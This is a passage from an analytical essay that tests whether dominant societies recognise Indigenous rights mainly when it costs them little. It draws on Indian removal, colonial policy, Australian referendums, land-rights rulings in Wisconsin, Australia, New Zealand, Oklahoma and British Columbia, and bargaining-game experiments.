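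Opposition to Indian removal had some influence on voters. Jenkins and Gray found that House members from districts where Jackson had been weak lost a substantial share of their vote in the 1830 election if they had supported removal. They repeated the analysis for all 185 votes the House had taken before that election, and the four that best explained the results all concerned removal. But voting against a congressman requires little sacrifice, and the opposition in Congress soon shrank. In 1832 the Senate approved the Creek removal treaty by 43 to 0, perhaps because a signed treaty let senators say that the tribe had agreed. The Cherokee treaty of 1835, which a small faction signed against the wishes of most Cherokees, passed by 31 to 15, just enough for the required two thirds. Thousands of people died on the way west in the removals that followed.

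### Monarchs and ministers against settlers

In empires, the people who made the rules were even farther from the people who wanted the land. Charles V was in Europe when he issued the New Laws of 1542, which barred settlers from passing on their grants of Indian labour. Settlers in Peru, who lived off that labour, rebelled. In Mexico, officials suspended the most unpopular provisions in 1544 because they feared a similar revolt. Charles then sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, to Peru with pardons and the news that settlers could pass on their grants after all. Gasca raised an army, executed the rebel leader Gonzalo Pizarro in 1548, and gave the confiscated grants to settlers who had stayed loyal.

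Charles was more willing than the settlers to limit forced labour, which fits the explanation that distant people were kinder because they had less to lose. He also stood to gain revenue, because Indian tribute would return to the Crown as the grants expired. In the 1550s Peru's settlers offered his successor, Philip II, a huge sum to make their grants permanent. In 1560 Las Casas and another friar, Domingo de Santo Tomás, offered Philip 100,000 ducats more than whatever the settlers would pay, on behalf of Indian leaders. Even a sincere advocate like Las Casas evidently thought the king would need a financial reason to refuse the settlers. Philip never made the grants permanent for everyone.

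The revolt also shows that pressure can work against the weaker group. The settlers threatened to take the colony from the Crown, which made it much riskier for the Crown to protect the Indians.

Britain's House of Commons appointed a Select Committee on Aborigines in 1835, chaired by Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the parliamentary campaign against slavery. Its 1837 report described killing, disease and theft of land across the empire, and declared that native peoples had "an incontrovertible right to their own soil". The committee wanted governors, rather than colonial assemblies, to be responsible for protecting Indigenous people. It reasoned that settlers in nearly every colony had disputes with their Indigenous neighbours, so an assembly they elected would be judging its own case.

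The committee had other motives for restraint. It argued that mistreatment hurt trade and led to expensive wars, and British taxpayers paid for many of the soldiers. It did not propose to stop colonization, and it advised against treaties because the two sides were too unequal for treaties to protect the weaker one. So people in London had less to gain from Indigenous land than settlers did, but they could also save money by keeping the peace.

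The British government acted on some of the committee's advice. In 1838 it set up an office of protectors for Aboriginal people around Port Phillip, in what is now Victoria. That year stockmen murdered at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek in New South Wales, and the colonial government tried and hanged seven of them despite furious opposition from landowners and the Sydney press. Such prosecutions remained rare, and the colony abolished the protectors in 1849. During the 1850s Britain handed most of its Australian colonies over to elected settler parliaments, despite the committee's warning against doing so.

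Western Australia became self-governing in 1890. Britain put a clause in the colony's constitution requiring it to spend £5,000 a year on Aboriginal welfare, or 1 per cent of its revenue once that passed £500,000. The settlers resented the clause, especially after gold discoveries made 1 per cent a much larger sum, and their parliament repealed it in 1897 with London's consent. Ministers in London cared enough about Aboriginal welfare to require a small payment that cost Britain nothing, but they gave way rather than quarrel with the colony when it refused to keep paying.

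### Australia's votes in 1967 and 2023

Referendums allow a more direct test because every voter answers the same question on the same day. Australia's 1967 referendum was about the population count and the national parliament's powers. It did not give Aboriginal people the vote, although many Australians believe it did. All Aboriginal people had been able to vote in national elections since 1962, but enrolment was not compulsory for them (Bennett, 2001, *Indigenous voting rights in Australia*).

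In Australia's 1967 referendum on Aboriginal people, nearly 91 per cent voted Yes. Bennett (2004), in *The 1967 Aborigines Referendum*, reports that the No vote averaged 13.2 per cent in rural electorates and 7.5 per cent in urban ones. The No vote was highest in the three states with the largest proportions of Aboriginal residents. In the small north Queensland settlement of Georgetown, 62.9 per cent voted No. The Western Australian Museum's *Referendum Day* gives a No vote of 29 per cent for the vast inland electorate of Kalgoorlie, the highest of any electorate in the country.

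In 2023, Australians rejected a proposal for an advisory body known as the Voice. It would have had no power to block laws or spend public money on programmes, and parliament would have decided its membership and procedures. About 60 per cent voted No, and the proposal lost in every state.

| State or territory | No vote, 1967 (%) | No vote, 2023 (%) | Indigenous share of population, 2021 census (%) |
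|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 5.3 | 54 | 1.0 |
| New South Wales | 8.5 | 59 | 3.4 |
| Tasmania | 9.8 | 59 | 5.4 |
| Queensland | 10.8 | 68 | 4.6 |
| South Australia | 13.7 | 64 | 2.4 |
| Western Australia | 19.1 | 63 | 3.3 |
| Northern Territory | could not vote | 60 | 26 |

Victoria had the lowest No vote of any state in both the 1967 and 2023 Australian referendums on Indigenous people, and the same three states had the highest. But the Indigenous share of each state's population doesn't explain this order well. Tasmania has the largest share of any state, yet its No vote in 2023 was slightly below the national figure. South Australia has one of the smallest shares, and its No vote was above the national figure.

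Within states, city and country voters differed widely. According to Statista's *2023 indigenous voice to parliament referendum key figures*, 77.3 per cent voted Yes in the inner-city seat of Melbourne. The Daily Aus' *Regions overpower cities in Voice vote* reports that more than 72 per cent voted No in Durack and O'Connor, two enormous rural seats in Western Australia.

The idea that people are more generous when they have little to lose fits the rural votes only loosely, because neither proposal would have transferred any land. Some country voters may have expected land claims to follow, and in 1967 many cattle stations still depended on badly paid Aboriginal workers. Bennett thinks prejudice explains many of the No votes that year. Some western voters may have disliked giving more power to Canberra, an objection the *West Australian* newspaper raised at the time.

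Distance also doesn't explain the differences in voting within cities. The Centre for Independent Studies' *White demographics did not drive the Voice vote*, an opinion article from a free-market think tank, points out that Yes support was concentrated in wealthy suburbs near big-city centres. Most of the multicultural suburbs around Sydney and Melbourne voted No. Their residents lived about as far from contested land as people in the wealthy suburbs did, and had no more to lose from an advisory body.

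### What regional totals hide

Most Indigenous people in the Northern Territory's remote communities probably supported the Voice, although the table could suggest that Indigenous people in the territory rejected it. At Wadeye, a remote and mainly Aboriginal town, 92.1 per cent of votes were Yes, according to Statista. The Tally Room's *The Indigenous vote in rural electorates* notes that no federal seat has an Indigenous majority. The closest is Lingiari, which covers nearly all of the territory outside Darwin and has a population that is 40.3 per cent Indigenous.

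Suppose Indigenous people cast 30 per cent of the votes in a seat and 80 per cent of them vote Yes, while only 25 per cent of everyone else does. The seat votes 58.5 per cent No. Someone who saw only that total and the large Indigenous population could easily conclude that most Indigenous voters voted No. A town's total can also mislead people about rural white voters, because it doesn't show whether those who voted No were landowners protecting something or retired people who distrusted the government.

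Surveys avoid this problem by asking individuals. *Detailed analysis of the 2023 Voice to Parliament Referendum* (2023), from the Australian National University, found that No voters were more likely to live outside the capital cities, and also to be older, have less education and have low household incomes. These characteristics overlap, so the rural vote may partly reflect age and schooling.

### Why a cheap proposal lost

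The Voice failed, which is evidence against the idea that people grant recognition whenever they have little to lose. But one reason it failed is that the political parties disagreed. In 1967 all the main parties supported the change, and no member of parliament wrote an official case against it. In 2023 the main opposition parties campaigned for No, and no Australian referendum has passed without support from both sides. Voters in 1967 may therefore have cared less than the result suggests, since hardly anyone was giving them a reason to vote No.

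Voters also acted on what they expected to lose, which could be much more than they were likely to lose. Opponents said that the Voice would cause lawsuits and delay government decisions, and that a constitutional change would be hard to undo. A voter who cared a great deal about Indigenous people might have accepted those risks, but for one who cared only slightly, a vague suspicion was enough to make No the safer choice. The idea that people are generous when they have little to lose can therefore still be right, but it becomes harder to test, because almost any refusal can be put down to an imagined loss.

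Other voters objected on principle that a body for one group of citizens would divide the country by race, an objection much like Senator Watkins's case for termination. Some Indigenous politicians opposed the Voice too, either for this reason or because they wanted a treaty and thought an advisory body too weak. In the university's survey, people who thought land rights were unfair, or that Indigenous Australians could be as well off as everyone else if they tried harder, were more likely to vote No. Voters with these views saw little benefit in the Voice and could reject it even if they expected to lose nothing from it.

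## What happened when recognition became expensive again

Australians who voted on the Voice in 2023 had to guess what they might have to give up if an advisory body were created. A court ruling leaves less to guess. When a judge finds that an old treaty or a recent statute entitles an Indigenous group to fish, land or legal authority that other people have been treating as theirs, a promise that once required almost nothing of those people now requires a lot. Because the group hasn't become any more dangerous, such rulings are the clearest test available of whether recognition depended on how little it required of other people. If it did, recognition should shrink after the ruling.

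In the earlier example of the rule w·b + p ≥ c, recognizing a weak group with little land required a concern, w, of only 0.05. If a court then raises the cost from 0.5 to 3, a society that keeps the law must have a w of at least 0.3, and one that repeals it must have a lower w.

Legislatures can also cut the expensive parts of a right and keep the rest. If the low-cost explanation is right, we would expect them to cut the parts most valuable to other people. If the moral learning explanation is right, we would expect them to keep those parts too, or pay a fair price for taking them away. If pressure matters most, the outcome should depend on how many votes, lawsuits and allies the Indigenous group has. Some rights survive only because an angry legislature has no power to cancel them, so their survival is poor evidence that legislators care about the group.

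### Spearfishing in Wisconsin

The Ojibwe (Chippewa) of the upper Great Lakes ceded land to the United States in treaties of 1837, 1842 and 1854 but kept the right to hunt, fish and gather on it. According to PBS Wisconsin, the state government largely ignored those treaties, and its officers cited Ojibwe people for fishing without state licences and confiscated their equipment. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled in the Voigt case that the treaty rights still existed.

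Ojibwe fishers then began spearing walleye, a popular sport fish, on lakes outside their reservations. Crowds gathered at the boat landings to stop them. *After the Storm* (Loew and Thannum, 2011) describes people throwing rocks, trying to swamp boats and carrying signs that read "Save a Fish, Spear an Indian." Spearing did affect sport anglers, though less than the protests implied. Anglers caught far more walleye than the spearfishers did, and a joint federal, state and tribal study concluded in 1991 that spearing had not harmed the fish population. But the state reduced the number of walleye that anglers could keep on many lakes, and resort owners worried about losing customers.

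Bobo and Tuan's *Prejudice in Politics* (2006) used a 1990 survey of Wisconsin residents to find out why people opposed the treaty rights. The survey measured several possible reasons, including people's own stake in the dispute, their political outlook, their stereotypes of Indians and their feelings about them. It also measured whether people thought Indians were competing with whites for resources and influence.

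The last measure comes from a theory that the sociologist Herbert Blumer proposed in 1958. Bobo's *Prejudice as Group Position* developed it into a form that surveys can test. Blumer thought prejudice was mainly a sense of where one's group ought to stand in relation to others. Members of a dominant group feel entitled to certain things, such as good jobs or the fish in public lakes, and become hostile when they suspect another group wants them.

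Bobo and Tuan found that people who opposed the treaty rights tended to view Indians negatively and to see them as a competitive threat to whites. People's own material stake explained less of the opposition. A retired teacher in Milwaukee who never fished could therefore feel that whites were losing something, even though she was losing nothing herself. This may be one reason distance from contested land predicted votes on Indian removal so poorly.

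As with the Voice, someone who thinks people are generous when they have little to lose could attribute refusal to an imagined loss, in this case of status. The Wisconsin survey partly avoids this problem because it measured the sense of competition separately from opposition to the treaty rights. But it can't show which came first. People who already disliked the rights may have justified their dislike by saying the rights hurt whites.

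Many opponents said they objected to "special" rights for one group. Dudas's *In the Name of Equal Rights* argues that conservative legal activists who make this claim combine resentment of groups that have gained political influence with a principled belief in equal treatment, and that the two are hard to separate.

Wisconsin offered the Lac du Flambeau band of Ojibwe about $50 million to give up spearfishing, a treaty right, for ten years. In 1989 the band's members voted 439 to 366 to refuse. In 1991 a federal judge barred protesters from interfering with the fishers, and the state and the tribes agreed not to appeal the main rulings any further. Loew and Thannum report that the landing was quiet when two Ojibwe brothers went spearfishing at Trout Lake in April 2009.

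The treaty rights survived mainly because a state can't repeal a federal treaty. Congress could have, but didn't. The later calm is harder to explain. Since 1989 Wisconsin has required its schools to teach tribal history and sovereignty, which may have changed some minds. The walleye also didn't disappear, so anglers learned that the tribes' treaty rights harmed their own fishing less than they had feared.

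### Pastoral leases in Australia

When Australia's parliament passed the Native Title Act in 1993, ministers assumed that native title had ended wherever governments had leased land to graziers. These pastoral leases covered about 42 per cent of the country. In December 1996 the High Court ruled by four to three in *Wik Peoples v Queensland* that a pastoral lease did not necessarily end native title, and that the two could exist on the same land. Where they conflicted, the grazier's rights prevailed.

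The ruling required fairly little of graziers, who might have to let Aboriginal people hunt, camp or hold ceremonies on their cattle stations. It affected mining companies and state governments more. Under the 1993 Act, Aboriginal people with a registered claim had a right to negotiate before a government allowed mining on their land, and *Wik* extended that right to a much larger area. Governments had also been granting mining rights on pastoral leases since 1994 without following the Act's procedures, so some of those grants might be invalid.

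In 1997, Prime Minister John Howard held up a map on television and warned that Aboriginal people could have a veto over development on 78 per cent of the country. They had a right to negotiate but not a veto, because an arbitrator could approve a mine if the talks failed. Howard's amendments passed in July 1998, after the Senate had twice refused to accept them in the form he wanted. Brian Harradine, the independent senator with the deciding vote, won some changes and then gave way because he feared the government would otherwise fight an election about race.

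The amendments validated the doubtful grants and confirmed that many kinds of lease and all private freehold had permanently ended native title. They also let states replace the right to negotiate on pastoral land with weaker rights. Native title survived on most pastoral leases, and anyone who lost it under the amendments could claim compensation. The amendments also made it easier for companies and Aboriginal groups to reach binding agreements about land, and they have since registered more than a thousand. In 1999 the United Nations committee on racial discrimination criticized the amendments for favouring other landholders over Aboriginal ones.

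Parliament kept the right to hunt and hold ceremonies, which cost other people little, but reduced the right to bargain with miners, which could cost them a great deal. This roughly fits the low-cost explanation. But Parliament did not abolish native title, and by the early 2020s courts had recognized it over roughly 40 per cent of Australia, usually alongside other people's rights.

The amount owed for extinguished native title is still growing. In 2019 the High Court awarded about A$2.5 million for losses in one small Northern Territory town. In March 2025 it ruled in *Commonwealth v Yunupingu* that the federal government could owe compensation for native title it had impaired in the territory long before 1975. The claimants were seeking up to A$700 million over land used for mining. The response to that ruling will test moral learning better than the response to *Wik* did, because the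 government will have to pay for land instead of sharing it.

### The foreshore in New Zealand

New Zealand's dispute began when Māori tribes at the top of the South Island struggled to get permits to farm mussels there, so they asked the Māori Land Court to declare the foreshore and seabed their customary property. In June 2003 the Court of Appeal ruled unanimously in *Ngati Apa* that the Land Court could hear the claim. The ruling did not award any land, and some of the judges warned that the tribes might find ownership hard to prove.

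The Labour government announced within days that it would legislate. Many voters thought the beaches belonged to everyone and feared losing access to them. In January 2004 the opposition leader, Don Brash, attacked what he called special treatment for Māori, and his party's support jumped in the polls. The Foreshore and Seabed Act, passed that November, made the Crown the owner of the public foreshore and seabed and prevented Māori from claiming ownership through the courts. Parts of the foreshore that were already privately owned stayed private. If the government had been concerned only with public access, it would have had a reason to act against those owners too.

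About 15,000 people marched to Parliament in protest. Tariana Turia, a Labour minister, left the party and helped found the Māori Party, which won four of the seven Māori seats in 2005 and five in 2008. The National Party, which took office in 2008, wanted the Māori Party's support, and in 2011 Parliament replaced the 2004 law with the Marine and Coastal Area Act.

Under the 2011 Act, nobody owns most of the foreshore and seabed. A Māori group can win customary marine title to an area if it has held the area according to custom and used it exclusively since 1840 without substantial interruption. The title lets the group refuse permission for some developments, but the group can't sell the area, and the public keeps its general right of access. Restoring the right to go to court therefore required the government to give up much less than recognizing ordinary ownership would have.

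In 2023 the Court of Appeal interpreted the test in a way that made title easier to win. The Supreme Court rejected much of that interpretation in December 2024, but the government went ahead with a stricter law in October 2025. The justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, says the changes restore Parliament's original intent, according to RNZ's *National Iwi Chairs Forum backs court case challenging amendments* (2026). The changes are retrospective, so some applicants have to start again.

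Families from Ruapuke Island, off the southern coast, won customary marine title in August 2025 and then had to reargue their case under the new law. They won again in February 2026, Te Ao Māori News reported in *High Court reaffirms customary marine title for Ruapuke Island under tougher law* (2026). Another group, Ngāti Manuhiri, has challenged the changes in court. Its chair, Mook Hohneck, told RNZ that the changes conflict with the apology and the promise of a better relationship in the group's settlement with the Crown. Labour, which had passed the much harsher law of 2004, promised in October 2026 to reverse the changes as a general election approached, Waenga reported in *Cushla Tangaere-Manuel* (2026).

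### The Treaty Principles Bill

New Zealand's courts and statutes refer to the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, but Parliament has never fully defined them. In November 2024 ACT, a small party in the governing coalition, introduced a bill to define them. Under its definition, Māori would have had different rights from other people only where a treaty settlement provided for them. The definition would have taken effect only if voters approved it in a referendum.

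Around 42,000 people protested at Parliament. A parliamentary committee received about 300,000 written submissions, and roughly 90 per cent opposed the bill. On 10 April 2025 Parliament rejected it by 112 to 11, with only ACT in favour. Many of the people who helped to defend recognition were not Māori and had nothing obvious to gain.

The vote is still weak evidence of moral learning. People who write to a committee are not a random sample of voters, and National had said from the start that it would support the bill only at its first vote. Keeping the existing principles also required no new land or money. Six months later the same Parliament made customary marine title harder to win. It had kept a general principle but cut a specific right that could block developments, as we would expect if a stronger group is more generous when it has less to lose. Differences in public pressure would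 also predict this outcome, since the changes to marine title drew a petition of almost 20,000 signatures and much smaller protests than the bill had.

The government continued its efforts after the bill was defeated. The Waitangi Tribunal has since found that other reforms breach the principles of the treaty, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Waitangi Tribunal issues scathing report into govt’s Treaty reforms*.

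### Reservations in eastern Oklahoma

In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never abolished the reservation it promised the Muscogee (Creek) Nation after removing the tribe from the South-east. Other courts soon applied the same reasoning to neighbouring reservations. Together, the reservations cover more than 40 per cent of Oklahoma, including most of Tulsa.

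*McGirt* changed who could prosecute crimes, since states generally can't try Indians for crimes on a reservation, and it raised the possibility that Oklahoma would lose power over taxes and regulation too. Nobody lost a house or a farm because of it. Governor Kevin Stitt, who is a Cherokee citizen, became the ruling's best-known opponent. In his Wall Street Journal article *Nearly Imposed Anarchy on Oklahoma* (2026), he complained that federal prosecutors had too few staff and that tribal courts could impose sentences of no more than three years. The tribes took on much of the extra work, as KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026) reports.

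Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* that the state could prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Many lawyers had thought only the federal government could do this. The vote was again five to four. Amy Coney Barrett, who replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg between the two cases, joined the four justices who had dissented in *McGirt*. That one appointment is enough to explain the different result, even if Americans cared about tribes as much as before. The Court also refused to reconsider *McGirt*.

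Since then, courts have mostly confined *McGirt* to criminal law. Oklahoma's supreme court ruled that a Muscogee citizen who lived and worked on the reservation still owed state income tax, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in April 2026, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Not Hearing New Case Regarding McGirt* (Bartlesville Radio, 2026). In October a federal appeals court upheld the state's authority to run environmental programmes on tribal lands, according to *Clarifying Narrow Nature of McGirt* (Tulsa Today, 2026). A month later the same court was due to hear arguments about whether the Osage still have a reservation and about the Muscogee Nation's authority over citizens of other tribes, according to *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases* (Pablo, 2026).

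Tulsa, the city most affected by *McGirt*, settled its dispute with the Muscogee Nation over criminal jurisdiction. In May 2026 the state's supreme court voided the agreement because the governor and the legislature had not approved it (Owens, *Oklahoma Justices Void Tulsa-Creek Jurisdiction Settlement*, 2026). In this case the people closest to the dispute were more willing to share authority than the state government was. They also had more to gain from a workable arrangement for their police.

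Congress could abolish the reservations by law but has not. One reason is probably that *McGirt* did not threaten private property. Another is the tribes' political influence. Stitt writes that members of Oklahoma's congressional delegation, state legislators and former governors all urged him to accept a broad reading of the ruling, and that tribes spend millions on election campaigns. He meant this as criticism, but it is also evidence that pressure helped protect the reservations.

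### Title and consent in British Columbia

In 2019 British Columbia's legislature unanimously passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA). It committed the province to bring its laws into line with a United Nations declaration, under which governments should seek Indigenous peoples' free and informed consent before approving projects on their land. The province said at the time that it did not intend to give the UN declaration "legal force and effect", according to Mondaq's *From Mineral Tenures To Nuclear Projects*. Forseth's *BC Conservatives face a rough ride repealing DRIPA*, a hostile account of the Act, quotes the minister responsible as saying it was not "designed to have our laws struck down." Legislators could therefore vote for it without expecting to give up much.

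In August 2025, after a 513-day trial, a provincial judge ruled in *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada* that the Cowichan hold Aboriginal title to about 300 hectares in Richmond, where they once had a fishing village. Aboriginal title is a group's collective right to land it has long occupied, and section 35 of Canada's constitution protects it. The judge declared most of Canada's and Richmond's titles there invalid but suspended that declaration for 18 months to allow negotiations, according to JFK Law's *In landmark Cowichan Tribes decision, BC Supreme Court addresses coexistence*.

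Part of the area belongs to private owners. The Cowichan did not ask the court to cancel these owners' titles (Powless, 2026, *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*), but the judge described Aboriginal title as the senior interest. Carpay writes in *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners' property titles* that no property in the area had sold in the fifteen months after the ruling, and that appraisers valued commercial property 40 to 70 per cent lower than before. Carpay heads a legal campaign group that opposes the ruling, so these figures need independent confirmation. The provincial government took the problem seriously enough to offer up to C$150 million in loan guarantees.

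The second ruling came in December 2025, when the province's Court of Appeal decided in *Gitxaała v. British Columbia* that DRIPA had immediate legal effect. The court also found the online system for registering mining claims inconsistent with the UN declaration, because people could claim minerals without anyone first consulting the Indigenous peoples affected (Miller Thomson, *UNDRIP Becomes Enforceable Law In BC*, 2026).

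Premier David Eby's New Democrats, who had written the Act, were the first to try to weaken it. They appealed, and Eby said that changing the law was non-negotiable. When First Nations leaders objected, he proposed suspending it instead, then put off any change until the autumn. *B.C.'s DRIPA drama, explained* (Waters, 2026) quotes him as admitting that a leader can "move off confidently in the wrong direction."

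Eby then called an early election for 24 October 2026 and lost to the Conservatives, who had promised to repeal DRIPA and won 63 seats to the New Democrats' 28. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Next premier pledges to work with First Nations* (2026) notes that the Conservative platform put repeal in its section on private property, and that some observers attribute the party's success around Richmond to the Cowichan ruling. But the trade war with the United States, living costs and health care were much bigger issues in the campaign, so the election was not a referendum on DRIPA. According to Joveski's *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case* (2026), the new attorney general asked the Supreme Court of Canada in early December to delay the *Gitxaała* appeal until after the legislature's spring 2027 session, because repeal would make most of the appeal irrelevant.

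Repealing DRIPA would not undo the Cowichan ruling, as even Carpay acknowledges, because that ruling rests on the constitution. It also would not remove the constitutional duty to consult about mining. The first judge in *Gitxaała* found that the claims system breached that duty, although he thought DRIPA created no enforceable rights. The new government plans to repeal DRIPA, but much of the burden comes from constitutional recognition, which it can't repeal. First Nations will keep some bargaining power because the government also wants pipelines and mines, which may be difficult to build without their cooperation.

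The Cowichan case is still under appeal. First Peoples Law (2026) reports in its weekly news list that a judge refused in June 2026 to reopen the case for a large landowner, and that by October the parties appealing the ruling were asking for a stay. Carpay expects the main appeal to begin in November 2027. He would prefer the approach of New Brunswick's Court of Appeal, which refused to declare Aboriginal title over private lots but left open the possibility that the government might owe compensation. Compensation would spread the cost across all taxpayers instead of leaving it with a few owners, so it would be a fairer test of how much Canadians care.

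### Which explanation fits

The cases differ in what governments and courts took away, and in what it cost other people to keep the rest.

| Case | What governments or courts withdrew | What survived | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin spearfishing | Nothing lasting; tribes refused offers to buy the right | Hunting, fishing and gathering outside reservations | Lower catch limits for anglers; policing of boat landings |
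| *Wik*, Australia | Much of the right to negotiate over mining; title under many other leases | Native title alongside most pastoral leases | Access for Aboriginal people; compensation not yet fully known |
| *Ngati Apa*, New Zealand | Court claims to ownership (2004); easier test for marine title (2025) | Marine title under a stricter test | Māori permission for some developments |
| Treaty Principles Bill, New Zealand | Nothing | Existing treaty principles | Little beyond existing legal duties |
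| *McGirt*, Oklahoma | Exclusive federal power over crimes against Indians by non-Indians; tax and environmental claims | Reservations; limits on state prosecution of Indians | More work for federal and tribal courts |
| *Cowichan* and DRIPA, British Columbia | Nothing yet; repeal of DRIPA planned for 2027 | Constitutional title and duty to consult, with *Cowichan* under appeal | Uncertainty for owners; loan guarantees; slower mining claims |

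British Columbia and New Zealand's 2004 foreshore law best fit the explanation that the stronger group is generous when it gives up little. British Columbia's Act passed unanimously, but a promise to repeal it came within seven years, after courts gave it an effect that its drafters had said it would not have. Australia's 1998 amendments also fit this explanation fairly well. Pressure better explains why New Zealand restored access to the courts in 2011, and it was probably a large part of why the Treaty Principles Bill failed. In Wisconsin and Oklahoma, recognition survived mainly because state governments could not overrule federal law, although Congress's decision to leave that law alone fits either explanation.

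None of the cases is a clear example of moral learning, but governments withdrew less recognition than we would expect if concern had stayed as small as it was in the 1880s. In 1903, the US Supreme Court let Congress take treaty land without consent. In 1998, the Australian parliament ended native title on many leases but accepted that it had to compensate the people who lost it. A modest rise in concern would explain the difference, but so would Indigenous groups now having lawyers, voters and international allies. We can't tell from these cases how much each contributed.

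These cases also probably make recognition seem to fail more often than it does, because they are well known for the conflict they caused. Canada's multibillion-dollar settlements went ahead despite their cost. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada recognized the Tsilhqot'in people's title to about 1,750 square kilometres of remote British Columbia, and the province did not try to reverse it. In 2024 the province recognized Haida title throughout Haida Gwaii by agreement, without waiting for a court order. However, the Tsilhqot'in were not seeking private land by the time their case reached the Supreme Court, and the Haida agreement protected private owners. Gowling WLG's *Aboriginal title in Metro Vancouver* describes *Cowichan*, the case that produced the backlash, as the first urban title case to include private land.

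## Experiments on how people treat those with little or no power

Rulings such as *McGirt* and *Cowichan* increased the sacrifice that recognition required, while the Indigenous group stayed about as dangerous as before. In a laboratory, psychologists can instead hold the sacrifice fixed (c in the rule w·b + p ≥ c) and change how much the weaker person can do about a bad offer (p), which almost never happens in history.

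If the stronger person's concern for the weaker person, w, stays the same, offers should fall as the weaker person loses power and be lowest when no power is left. If offers rise again at that point, people must care more when the other person is completely powerless. That would be evidence that the end of a rivalry can produce kindness, as well as reducing what the stronger person gives up to be kind.

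### The ultimatum game and its variants

Most of these experiments start from the ultimatum game, which the economist Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982. One of two strangers, the allocator, proposes how to divide some money between them, and the other, the recipient, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the recipient rejects it, both get nothing. A recipient who cared only about money would accept anything above zero, so a selfish allocator who expected this would offer almost nothing. In practice, allocators often propose an equal split, and most recipients reject offers below 30 per cent, according to Leliveld (2009), in *Ethics in economic decision-making*.

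An equal offer in the ultimatum game may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection. The review *If it walks like fairness, and quacks like fairness, it sometimes is* (2009) calls these true fairness and instrumental fairness. The dictator game removes the fear, because the recipient cannot reject what the allocator offers. Christoph Engel's 2011 survey of dictator experiments found that allocators gave away about 28 per cent on average, well below the usual ultimatum offer but well above zero.

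In 1996 Ramzi Suleiman devised the delta game, which falls between the ultimatum game and the dictator game. If the recipient rejects the offer, both shares are multiplied by a set factor. The table shows what happens to a 60/40 split of 100 chips if the recipient rejects it.

| Factor | Allocator's chips after rejection | Recipient's chips after rejection | Largest offer that fear of losing chips could explain |
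|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ultimatum game) | 0 | 0 | almost 100 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| 1 (same result as the dictator game) | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The last column follows from the rules. When the factor is 0.9, an allocator who offers nothing still keeps 90 chips if the recipient rejects the offer, so he can't be offering more than 10 to protect his own chips. Such a recipient is a little like a people who can still raid the frontier but can't stop settlers from taking the land. Suleiman found that offers tended to fall as the factor rose.

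### People who are fair only when it pays

In a 2000 article subtitled "Sometimes it pays to be powerless," Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt tested whether allocators would exploit a recipient's ignorance. They first used an ultimatum game, in which the recipient could reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. The 100 chips were worth twice as much to the allocator as to the recipient, so an equal division of the money required giving the recipient about 67 chips. When recipients knew this, allocators often offered them twice as many chips as they kept for themselves. When recipients didn't know, allocators offered less, because an equal split of the chips would look fair. In a dictator version, where recipients could not reject the offer, allocators did not exploit their ignorance in the same way.

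van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, asked which people behave like this. They first gave students nine choices between ways of sharing points with a stranger. One choice was between 500 points each, 560 for oneself and 300 for the other person, and 500 for oneself and 100 for the other. Prosocial people mostly chose the equal division. The researchers grouped everyone who consistently maximized either their own points or their lead over the other person as "proselfs".

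In the first experiment, with 108 students at Maastricht University, students who put their own gain first (proselfs) offered 58 chips when the recipient knew what the chips were worth and 43 when the recipient did not. Prosocial students offered 59 and 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups offered fewer than the 67 chips that would have split the money equally.

The second experiment used the delta game with 183 students at Leiden University. The factor was 0 for some students, as in the ultimatum game, and 0.9 for others.

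| Allocators | Mean offer, factor 0 | Mean offer, factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Proselfs | 45.8 | 31.7 |
| Prosocials | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Both groups | 47.3 | 38.7 |

Proselfs and prosocials behaved almost the same when recipients could do real damage. When recipients could do little, proselfs offered almost a third less, while the small drop among prosocials was not statistically significant. Proselfs made these low offers even though they expected recipients to be unhappy with them and quite possibly to reject them. More than half of the students the researchers could classify were prosocial, so most people hardly changed their behaviour even though the average offer fell by almost 9 chips. Likewise, a country that becomes harsher towards a weakened group may contain many people whose views have not changed, and who only seemed to agree with everyone else while the group was strong.

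Pure self-interest is a poor description even of the proselfs, the people whom the test classified as selfish. They offered 32 chips, three times the largest amount that could have protected their own earnings, so fear of rejection doesn't fully explain their offers. They may also have cared a little about the recipient, wanted to think well of themselves or followed a habit of sharing.

### When the recipient has no power left

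van Dijk and colleagues deliberately stopped at 0.9, because at 1 the recipient's answer would make no difference. Their results therefore say nothing about complete powerlessness. Michel Handgraaf and several colleagues took that further step in *Less power or powerless* (2008), with a modified ultimatum game that included recipients who had no power at all. Allocators lowered their offers as the balance of power moved in their favour, but offered more when the recipient was completely powerless.

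Handgraaf and colleagues explain the rise by arguing that allocators still see a recipient with a weak veto as an opponent and can look for the lowest offer unlikely to be rejected, whereas they may feel responsible for a recipient with no veto, who depends on them entirely. In a statistical test, this sense of responsibility accounted for the higher offers. The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who had already decided to be generous may have described themselves as responsible afterwards.

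Recipients did not expect this generosity. They preferred more power to less and thought it would bring them more money, especially when the alternative was having none. They were wrong about what a powerless recipient would get in the experiment, but outside it they would have good reasons to keep even a weak veto. An allocator can stop feeling a duty to give, and a powerless recipient then has no way to object. The Menominee had hardly any power over Congress, but this did not lead Congress to treat them better when it terminated their tribe.

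The result shows that powerless recipients did better than nearly powerless ones, but not that they did better than recipients with a full veto. Engel's average for dictator games is also lower than the 39 chips the Leiden students offered when the factor was 0.9. Those numbers come from different laboratories and participants, so they can't refute a comparison made within one study, but they are a reason not to expect the rise everywhere.

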